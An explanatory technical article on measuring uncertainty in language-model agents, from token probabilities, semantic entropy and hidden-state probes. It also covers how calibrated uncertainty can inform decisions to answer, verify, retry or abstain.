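# Uncertainty in the hidden states of language-model agents, and its use in deciding whether to trust, verify, retry or abstain

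## How an agent commits to an output, and how its uncertainty is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly picks an action, such as a web search, a database query or a message to a user, and reads the result before picking the next one. At each step the model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, but the rest of the program receives only one. A search engine, for example, receives the query but not the probabilities of that query and its alternatives. Researchers have asked, mostly since 2025, whether the model's internal numbers still contain information about this uncertainty after the choice, and whether a developer can use it to decide when to trust the output, check it, try again or decline to answer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this information latent uncertainty if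 the output does not fully preserve it and a later decision can use it.

### From input to tool call

Suppose a user asks a search agent, "When did Georgia adopt its current flag?" The country adopted its flag in 2004 and the US state in 2003, so the agent has to choose which Georgia to search for.

The model first splits its input (instructions, the question, any earlier search results) into tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. It passes these through a stack of layers. At every layer and every token position it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from the tokens up to that point. These vectors are large: 2,560 numbers in Qwen3.5-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, the two small open-weight models that Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, mainly studied. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position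 into a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the agent has written "Georgia" as the first word of its query, and the probabilities for the next token are 0.51 for "country", 0.47 for "state" and 0.02 for everything else. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model writes "country". Random sampling would pick "state" in about 47 of 100 runs. The model adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the computation until it has a full query, "Georgia country flag adopted". The surrounding software parses this as a tool call and sends it to the search engine.

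That query is the agent's committed output, meaning the single answer, query, tool call or plan that it emits and passes to later steps. If "country" had had a probability of 0.99, the query would have been identical. Shi and colleagues call this a many-to-one projection, because a near-tie and a confident decision can produce the same text.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the step formally. Let E be the environment state (the log of the interaction so far plus the state of any database), O an observation such as a search result, and A an action. At turn i:

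A_i ~ P(· | E_{i−1}, O_{i−1})
E_i = h(E_{i−1}, O_{i−1}, A_i)
O_i ~ P(· | A_i, E_i)

The agent draws an action from a distribution over actions, a fixed rule h updates the state, and the environment returns an observation. The distribution affects later steps only through the action drawn.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Much of the method for measuring this kind of doubt comes from two earlier papers. In the first, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that models of up to 52 billion parameters could partly predict whether their own answers were correct. Researchers at Google DeepMind later reported, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), that boosting internal confidence signals made models abstain less often, while suppressing them made models abstain more often. The other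 early paper, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), introduced a measure of how far a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended this measure to paragraph-length text and to models that do not reveal their probabilities in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

A developer can estimate a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, its stated confidence, disagreement among repeated samples, or its hidden states. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same four categories.

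Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For a single decision, the probabilities at the first token where the options differ are often enough. For example, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of the token that opens a tool call by the sum of that probability and the probability of the best alternative token. Under greedy decoding, a value above 0.5 means that the model makes the call.

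A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the text gets longer. Ten tokens at a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every token. Averaging the log-probabilities over the length removes this effect, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that the correction has little theoretical justification. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that many strings express the same meaning, so a low probability may reflect only a choice between phrasings. Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently provide output probabilities.

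Stated confidence avoids the access problem because the developer only has to ask the model for it. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked models for a score from 0 to 100, before they answered in one version and after they answered in another. Kadavath and colleagues used a hybrid method in which they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the score. In the Google DeepMind experiments, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did, though it still helped predict when the models would abstain. Oh and colleagues add that an agent's growing and noisy context tends to inflate stated confidence.

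### Disagreement among repeated samples

A model that has no firm answer will often give different answers when a developer runs the same question several times. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The developer samples a set of answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a "discrete" version, which takes p(c) to be the group's share of the samples and so needs only the text.

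Suppose the developer asks about Georgia's flag 20 times. Twelve answers mean 2004, five mean 2003 and three mean 2001, the year of an earlier state flag. The shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.15 ln 0.15) = 0.306 + 0.347 + 0.285 = 0.938

The entropy ranges from 0, when all 20 answers agree, to ln 20 (about 3.00), when no two agree. If all 20 answers were worded differently, an entropy computed over distinct strings would be about 3.00, even though twelve of the answers agree in meaning.

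Two answers share a meaning, and so belong in the same group, if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges whether they do. The model Kuhn and colleagues used matched hand labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another. Grouping can also be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues show a case in which "1 October 1998" and "1998" landed in different groups, which inflated the entropy.

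The entropy of 0.938 does not show why the answers differ. The split between 2004 and 2003 comes from an ambiguous question, which the user could clarify, while 2001 is a mistake that a search might correct. The method also cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. If the model had answered 2001 all 20 times, the entropy would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such errors.

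Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question for their main tests. An agent that did the same at each of 50 steps would need 500 generations, and Oh and colleagues consider the approach infeasible for long interactions.

### Hidden states and probes

Reading hidden states needs no repeated sampling, but it does need access to the model's internals and, usually, a set of labeled examples. The standard tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes

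p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer and token position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

To train a probe, a researcher might put 1,000 questions to the model, save h for each one, and label each answer right or wrong. An optimizer then adjusts w and b so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels on 700 of the questions. The model does not change. The researcher must then score the probe on the remaining 300, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 700 labels almost perfectly by memorizing them. The choice of layer should not depend on the 300 test questions either, and Han and colleagues kept their test data out of every such selection. A harder test uses questions from a different dataset. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe of this type did well on the kind of question it had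 trained on and worse on others.

A probe's success on held-out questions shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small sentence-reading networks. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same amount of ordinary text. For one type of network, probes recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from word representations that the networks inherited from earlier training.

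Cheng and colleagues found something similar in tool use. They counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Probes could often detect from the hidden states whether a tool was needed, most clearly in arithmetic. Yet the four models they tested called a tool needlessly, or failed to call one they needed, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic questions. When they traced individual cases, they found that most of the errors occurred on questions where the probe had correctly detected whether a tool was needed but the model acted otherwise.

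Better controls can narrow down what a probe has found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorizing. A probe that does well on these tasks reveals little about the model. Testing whether the model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

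The position of the probe also matters, particularly for claims about when an agent commits. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases decode a reasoning model's decision to call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. By contrast, the probe in *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied a different kind of decision, did no better than a text-only baseline through three-quarters of the reasoning and became nearly perfect only at the very end. Han and colleagues give a reason to be careful with both kinds of result. A reasoning text names several candidates, and the hidden state has to encode each name just before it appears, so a probe that appears to read a decision may be reading the next word. On a synthetic task, at the token before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that upcoming name 96.6% of the time.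 It identified the model's eventual answer, which was correct, only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The effect is not universal, because with another model, task and type of probe, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the upcoming name.

### How to score an uncertainty signal

Accuracy is a poor measure of these signals because, if a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a signal that never raises an alarm is right 70% of the time. Most studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignores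 meaning. Failures seem harder to predict for agents. Oh and colleagues tested token-based scores and stated confidence on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and measured AUROCs from 0.468 to 0.685.

AUROC depends only on order. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves: a score is calibrated if answers that get 80% confidence turn out to be right 80% of the time. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 earns 0.25. The two can come apart completely, as in these four invented answers:

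| Answer | Outcome | Confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right (1) | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| B | right (1) | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| C | wrong (0) | 0.97 | 0.9409 |
| D | wrong (0) | 0.96 | 0.9216 |

Both right answers rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 97.5% although only half the answers are right, and the Brier score is 0.466, much worse than the constant guess. Conversely, giving all four answers a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

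Kadavath and colleagues found a milder case in practice. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions to predict whether it would know an answer, then tested it on arithmetic. It ranked the arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042.

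For an agent that may decline to answer, a more direct measure is accuracy at a given rejection rate, which is the share of the remaining answers that are correct after the most uncertain ones are discarded. (Farquhar and colleagues label this by the share kept, so their "80%" means that 20% were discarded.) In the table, rejecting half the answers raises accuracy from 50% to 100% despite the poor calibration. Poor calibration would matter under a rule fixed in advance, such as "search again if confidence is below 0.8", which would never trigger a search here.

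Which signal works best can depend on the share of claims rejected. In a test on 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues got the highest accuracy from semantic entropy when they rejected less than about 20% of the claims. When they rejected more, a version of the true-or-false question gave slightly higher accuracy.

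## Defining the uncertainty that an output leaves behind

Under Shi and colleagues' full definition, latent uncertainty must lie in the model's internal numbers, such as its hidden states or the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens. The committed output must not fully preserve this uncertainty, and the uncertainty must help a later component decide whether to trust the output, verify it, retry, ask for clarification, abstain or take another route. A component can be a tool, a checking program, a second agent or the same agent's next step. A handoff occurs when one component passes an output to the next.

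These conditions exclude most of what a hidden state contains. The state at the end of a search query probably encodes the query's language, but anyone can see that from the query itself. It may also encode uncertainty between two spellings that return the same results, but knowing about it would not change what anyone does next.

Shi and colleagues list several kinds of doubt: competing hypotheses, hidden disagreement, sensitivity to the prompt or context, unstable tool choice, conflicting evidence, ambiguous intent, and uncertainty about the source of the risk. They stress that different kinds call for different responses.

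### Interface collapse and confidence laundering

Their formal argument treats the agent's choice as a rule Φ, such as "take the most probable option", which turns a probability distribution π over possible outputs into a single output y* = Φ(π). They give an example with three possible search queries:

| Distribution | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
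| π₁ | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 | 0.23 |
| π₂ | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 | 1.10 |

The maximum entropy for three options is ln 3, also about 1.10, so the agent has almost no preference under π₂. The search engine still receives Query 1 in both cases. Shi and colleagues call this loss of a distinction "interface collapse". A single fixed output has an entropy of 0, so they suggest the entropy of π as a simple measure of how much uncertainty the interface removed.

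A later component that sees only the query can still estimate the risk, but its estimate is some function g(y*). The query is the same in both cases, so the estimate is too:

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) implies g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

Even so, the later component can learn from past runs how often a query is right. Suppose each distribution occurs in half of all runs, and Query 1 is right 95% of the time under π₁ and 36% under π₂. The component could then estimate a 65.5% chance that Query 1 is right. This estimate would be well calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.5 because it is the same for every run. If the component also received the probability of the chosen query, it could rank the runs with an AUROC of about 0.83.

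Shi and colleagues expect the resulting harm to be confidence laundering, in which later components trust a fragile decision more than they should because its form makes it look reliable. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks as if someone had checked it. In one of their examples, a user asks for the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight*. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on a summary that mentions only Zimmer and gives his birthplace as Germany, so the next component has no reason to check the other composer.

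Interface collapse is a mathematical property of the rule Φ, whereas confidence laundering is a claim about how later components behave and needs separate evidence. For example, a component that treated every Query 1 as 65.5% reliable would lose the distinction between the two cases but would not be overconfident on average.

### What a later component can recover

In the formal argument, the later component receives only y*, but in most agent systems it receives more. If the next component in the soundtrack example also received the search results, it would have both names. An agent's own next step usually has the question, its earlier reasoning and the tool results in its context. A reasoning text that compares three queries differs from one that goes straight to the first.

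Shi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They distinguish inheriting uncertainty, where some representation of the earlier doubt survives the handoff, from re-estimating it, where the later component must infer the risk from what it received. They accept that re-estimation is useful and often necessary, but argue that it happens after the handoff and cannot fully recover the state that produced the output.

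Inherited uncertainty also has a weakness, because it can go out of date. A near-tie between queries matters little once the chosen query has returned a page that plainly answers the question. The follow-up paper *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the inherited probabilities as new evidence arrives.

The reply is also weaker when the later component can run the same model. It could sample the query again. Ten samples would all be Query 1 about 60% of the time under π₁, but only about once in 27,000 attempts under π₂. It could also replay the original computation, since the same weights and tokens give the same hidden states, apart from small numerical differences. No information is lost then, although recovering it takes more computation. The argument for inheriting uncertainty is strongest where replay is impossible, for example when a second agent reads a long set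 of private documents and returns only a sentence, or when the later component runs on a different model.

A later component that resamples the model can also miss a correct answer that the model's hidden states could help identify. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a linear classifier to judge candidate answers from the models' hidden states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though it appeared in none of the model's 1,000 samples. But the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list of candidates themselves, which an agent in use cannot do.

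A different objection is that the formal argument is about a distribution over outputs, not hidden states. A developer with access to token probabilities can often send the relevant part of that distribution along with the query. In the example, one number, 0.95 or 0.36, would be enough. So the argument supports attaching some record of the doubt, which Shi and colleagues call an uncertainty carrier, but it does not show that the record has to come from hidden states.

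They do not claim that it must. They count confidence scores and written explanations as carriers of uncertainty, and say that no carrier is best in every setting. But they caution that such annotations can leave out which part of the decision was fragile and what to do about it. For example, a score of 0.36 does not show whether the agent should ask the user or search again.

However, a more detailed annotation could show that. In *NRR-Phi*, Saito (2026) proposes storing each alternative outside the model as a record with its content, context, weight and source, so that later steps can update the records instead of working from a single answer. Saito tests whether the update rules preserve the recorded alternatives, but not whether the alternatives are the right ones or whether an agent performs better with them. Saito also points out that a model that produces one sequence of text has not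 necessarily discarded the other interpretations internally.

Hidden states could still be worth passing on if they contain more information than token probabilities do. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier probing work that found information in hidden states beyond the model's next-token predictions, and examines how much of it remains in the token scores. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's factual knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. They say a model has "hidden knowledge" if some score based on its internal computations does better, by a clear margin, than every score based on its token probabilities. The internal score did better in all three models they tested, with an average relative gap of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

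Part of that gap may exist because Gekhman and colleagues trained the internal classifier on labeled questions, while the scores from token probabilities used no such training. Their criterion also compares two separate rankings, so it does not measure how much adding hidden states would help a developer who already has the token probabilities.

### Usable information

Whether something counts as latent uncertainty therefore depends on the task, because doubt matters only if it could change the next decision. It also depends on the reader, meaning the program that has to extract the doubt, and on what else that reader can see. Shi and colleagues compare against the committed output alone. A sharper test compares against everything the later component already has:

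I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Here Y is the target, such as whether the output is wrong, and h is the hidden state. B is the baseline, which consists of the committed output, the visible text and the token probabilities. V is a class of readers, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y | B) is the lowest average value of −ln f(Y) that any reader in V can achieve from the baseline, where f(Y) is the probability the reader assigned to the actual outcome. The difference measures how much the hidden state improves the prediction.

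In the example with three queries, a reader that sees only the query predicts a 34.5% chance of failure every time, and its average loss is 0.644 nats. If the hidden state reveals which distribution produced the query, adding it reduces the loss by 0.218 nats, to 0.426. But if the baseline already includes the probability of the chosen query, the loss is 0.426 without the hidden state, and adding the hidden state does not reduce it further. A probe on the hidden state alone would have an AUROC of 0.83 in both cases.

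The theory behind this measure comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which adapts Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematics of information, to account for the reader's abilities. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. For a reader who cannot break it, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates usable information. If V contains every possible function, Xu and colleagues' measure becomes Shannon's.

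The limit on the reader is essential because hidden states are computed from text. If the baseline includes all the text that the model read, an unlimited reader could rerun the model, and the hidden state would add nothing. A realistic reader may still gain a lot, since the model has already interpreted the text. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that features computed from data create no new information but can make existing information easier to use. A positive result therefore shows that hidden states help a particular reader, not that the information was missing from the visible text.

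*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) estimates the gain by training two probes, one on the baseline and the hidden state together, and the other on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. The estimate is the difference in their performance on new data. The more common method, which compares a probe trained on the hidden state alone with one trained on the baseline alone, can mislead. A hidden state that encoded only the cases the baseline gets wrong would look worse than the baseline, although adding it would fix every error.

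Hewitt and colleagues show the difference with ELMo, an older language model. They measured how much information about parts of speech its two upper layers contain beyond the identity of the word. With separate probes, the lower of the two layers scored 0.20 bits and the higher scored 0.16, which suggests that information fades in the higher layer. With combined probes, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, so most of what faded was information that the word itself already provides.

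These figures are averages over many examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when a reader would have predicted better by ignoring the extra input. A better prediction also doesn't always lead to a better decision. If an agent checks its answer whenever the estimated risk is above 10%, it will check whether the estimate is 40% or 60%.

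### Two experiments that come close to this test

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much hidden states add to a strong baseline, using AUROC instead of nats. It tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. In the open-ended task, the models had to recall the catalog identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist.

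The baseline combined the answer, its length and format, the text, the prompt, and a set of signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. For the open-ended task these signals also included the model's stated confidence. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of these sources and another to combine their scores. They then added one more score, from a probe on the hidden states:

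| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states on their own score highest in the open-ended task, but they add the least there because the baseline was already close to perfect. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data. In the multiple-choice task, Llama often wrote an explanation along with its answer. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain from Llama's hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039, so the visible text already contained part of what the hidden states had seemed to contribute.

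The gain might shrink further with a better reader of the text. The baseline represented text by the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, which misses much of its meaning, while the hidden states came from a model with billions of parameters. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a stronger reader. It studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only runs in which the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

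That looks like a large amount of latent uncertainty only when the probe is compared with token confidence alone. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe. On a second set of 1,164 questions, so did token confidence combined with simple features of the question. Adding hidden states to that combination improved it by about 0.05, but the statistical uncertainty was too large to confirm or rule out a real effect. Once several complete answers to the same question were available, Kirin could not measure any further benefit from the probe in deciding when to abstain, because agreement among the answers already provided the needed information.

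Both experiments concern single answers, where the later component can see everything the model read. In a handoff between agents, the later component may not see all of it. In the *LProp* experiments, the first component reads private evidence that the second never sees, and the carrier contains hidden-state content for each candidate answer. If the second component does better, the carrier may have passed on uncertainty, some of the evidence, or both. To isolate the effect of the uncertainty, the baseline would have to include the private evidence too.

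### Answer spread, error and ambiguity

The test also requires a choice of target Y. Researchers often use the word "uncertainty" for three different ones. Answer spread is the disagreement in meaning among repeated samples, which semantic entropy measures. The probability of error is the chance that the committed output is wrong. Ambiguity is a property of the request: it has more than one reasonable interpretation. The following invented results, with 20 samples per question, show how they come apart:

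| Request | Sampled answers | Answer spread (nats) | Wrong? | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Royalists 10, Parliamentarians 10 | 0.69 | No | No |
| When did the US state of Georgia adopt its current flag? | 2001 in all 20 | 0 | Yes | No |
| When did Georgia adopt its current flag? | 2004 in all 20 | 0 | Depends on which Georgia the user meant | Yes |

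The answer "2001" is a committed error, a consistent mistake that semantic entropy cannot detect. A probe trained to predict answer spread would classify it as safe and the two correct answers about the Civil War as risky.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the source of the Civil War question, tested how much this matters. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. They applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. The measures used token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence, but not hidden states. The researchers scored each measure by how well it picked out answers to reject, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect.

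Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one answer and 0.429 on those with several. Stated confidence fell much further, from 0.611 to 0.262. When the researchers mixed vague questions in with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444 and stated confidence 0.422. Having several valid answers made the uncertainty scores too high, while vagueness made them too low, so a model can look most confident when it should be asking what the user means. The paper recommends that a model abstain or look the answer up when it lacks knowledge, and ask the user a question when the request is ambiguous. If several answers are acceptable, the model can give any of them.

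Hidden states might help to tell these cases apart, but the evidence is mixed. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well several signals from Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether a question was ambiguous. On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators had marked for ambiguity, a probe on a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, both scored 0.56. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, the probe scored 0.60 and a count of the distinct answers scored 0.59.

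They also found that semantic entropy tracked errors closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. A system that took ambiguity into account predicted errors better, even on TriviaQA, where most questions have a single interpretation. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that general uncertainty measures, including those based on internal representations, get much worse on ambiguous questions. Reading hidden states does not solve the problem if the probe's training labels mix the targets.

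Another way to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge is to clarify the question and measure the uncertainty again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification reduced uncertainty most for questions its method had classed as ambiguous, and least where the method had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. But the differences could be small. In one test on AmbigQA, uncertainty fell by 28% for questions classed as ambiguous and 23% for those classed as having both problems.

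In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question from a search agent and labeled the question uncertain if the semantic entropy of the answers was high. Their probes predicted this label, which shows that the agent's hidden states contain information about how much its answers vary. The results do not show that the probes could find wrong answers, and a question would have been labeled certain if the agent had given the same wrong answer every time.

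In *LProp*, Shi and colleagues instead trained their estimator to predict whether the answer was wrong. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the estimator predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.808. Semantic entropy scored 0.753, and a hidden-state probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.690. Training directly on errors probably explains part of this advantage. But the estimator also received token probabilities and the length of the output, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the hidden states contributed.

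## When uncertainty should change what an agent does

What an agent should do next depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as how likely it is. A 10% chance of error may be fine for a restaurant suggestion but far too high for a bank transfer. Decision theory provides a way to compare the expected loss of each option and to work out how good an uncertainty signal must be before it is worth using.

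### Answering or abstaining

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. The penalty λ expresses how bad an error is compared with the benefit of a right answer. If the agent has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

The agent should answer when this is above 0, which means when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

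The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.9 when λ = 9. An agent that is 80% sure should answer in the first case, where it would average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and abstain in the second, where answering would average 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the idea of declining uncertain cases to work by C. K. Chow in 1957.

If abstaining carries a penalty a, for instance because the user then has to do the task, the threshold falls to (λ − a) / (1 + λ). With λ = 9 and a = 1, the agent should answer when its confidence is above 0.8.

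*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the confidence threshold in their instructions, such as 0.9 with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, but models may ignore it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in math, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that always answers and is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, so it would do better never to answer. Training on these scores does teach models to abstain, though *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty builds in a single threshold.

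The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. With λ = 9, an agent with the four overconfident answers from the calibration example would give all four and average −4. A developer with labeled examples could notice this and raise the cutoff to 0.975, which would keep only the two right answers and raise the average to 0.5. A bad ranking is harder to repair. Rabanser shows that recalibration cannot fix it if the scores stay in the same order.

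### When a check is worth its cost

For a check, let p be the probability that the output is wrong, L the cost of an uncaught error, c the cost of the check and s the share of errors that it catches. Without the check, the average loss is pL. With it, the agent pays c and still suffers the errors that slip through, so the loss is c + p(1 − s)L. If fixing a caught error costs nothing, checking is cheaper when

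p·s·L > c, or p > c / (s·L)

With L = 100, c = 5 and s = 0.8, the threshold is 5/80 = 0.0625, so the agent should check even an output that it is 90% sure is correct. At the threshold, 15 of every 16 outputs checked would be correct. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) cites value-of-information theory from the 1960s for comparing the expected gain from information with its cost in this way.

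A check can also reject right outputs. If it does so for a share f of them, and each false alarm costs F in needless work, the threshold rises to

p > (c + fF) / (sL + fF)

With F = 20, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the threshold from 0.0625 to 7/82, or about 0.085. A rate of 50% raises it to 15/90, or about 0.167.

An uncertainty signal helps only if it moves some outputs across the threshold. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong and that the check raises no false alarms. Never checking costs 10 per output on average, and always checking costs 7. The first two signals in this table each split the outputs into two groups of equal size:

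| Signal | AUROC | Best policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates of 13% and 7% | 0.58 | Check everything | 7.0 |
| Error rates of 18% and 2% | 0.72 | Check the riskier group | 5.3 |
| Perfect | 1 | Check only the wrong outputs | 2.5 |

The weakest signal ranks failures better than chance but saves nothing, because the failure rates in both of its groups are above the 6.25% threshold. Ten of the twelve AUROCs that Oh and colleagues measured for agents were below 0.65. Whether signals this weak are useful depends heavily on the costs.

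High uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to act, either, because the action has to be able to help. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) builds this into its instructions to a question-answering agent. The agent sees two estimates, its chance of being right without a search and its chance after one, and each search multiplies the final reward by a discount r. It should search when

r × p(right after search) > p(right now)

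With r = 0.9, an agent at 70% should search if searching would raise it to 80%, because 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is more than 0.70. An agent at 30% should answer at once if searching would raise it only to 32%, because 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.288, which is less than 0.30.

### Why a retry needs something new

A retry is useful if fresh attempts differ and if the agent or another checker can recognize a better one. For example, suppose an agent fails half the time on each of two tasks. In task A, every run on every question has an independent 50% chance of success. In task B, the agent always succeeds on half the questions and always fails on the other half.

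| Procedure | Success in task A | Success in task B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| One retry after a failure, perfect checker | 75% | 50% |
| Two retries after failures, perfect checker | 87.5% | 50% |
| One retry after a rejection, imperfect checker | 65% | 50% |
| Two attempts, one picked at random | 50% | 50% |

The imperfect checker in this example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In task A, 45% of first attempts are right and accepted. The checker rejects 40% of first attempts, and half of the second attempts are right, which adds 20 points. In task B, even a perfect checker only confirms that the agent has failed again.

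A probe that predicts failure for whole questions could be very accurate in task B, even though retrying there would be a waste. Answer spread is more useful for deciding whether to retry, because it is high in task A and zero in task B, where the agent gives the same wrong answer each time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, since models can reproduce common human misconceptions. Such an error may return on every attempt unless the agent receives new information.

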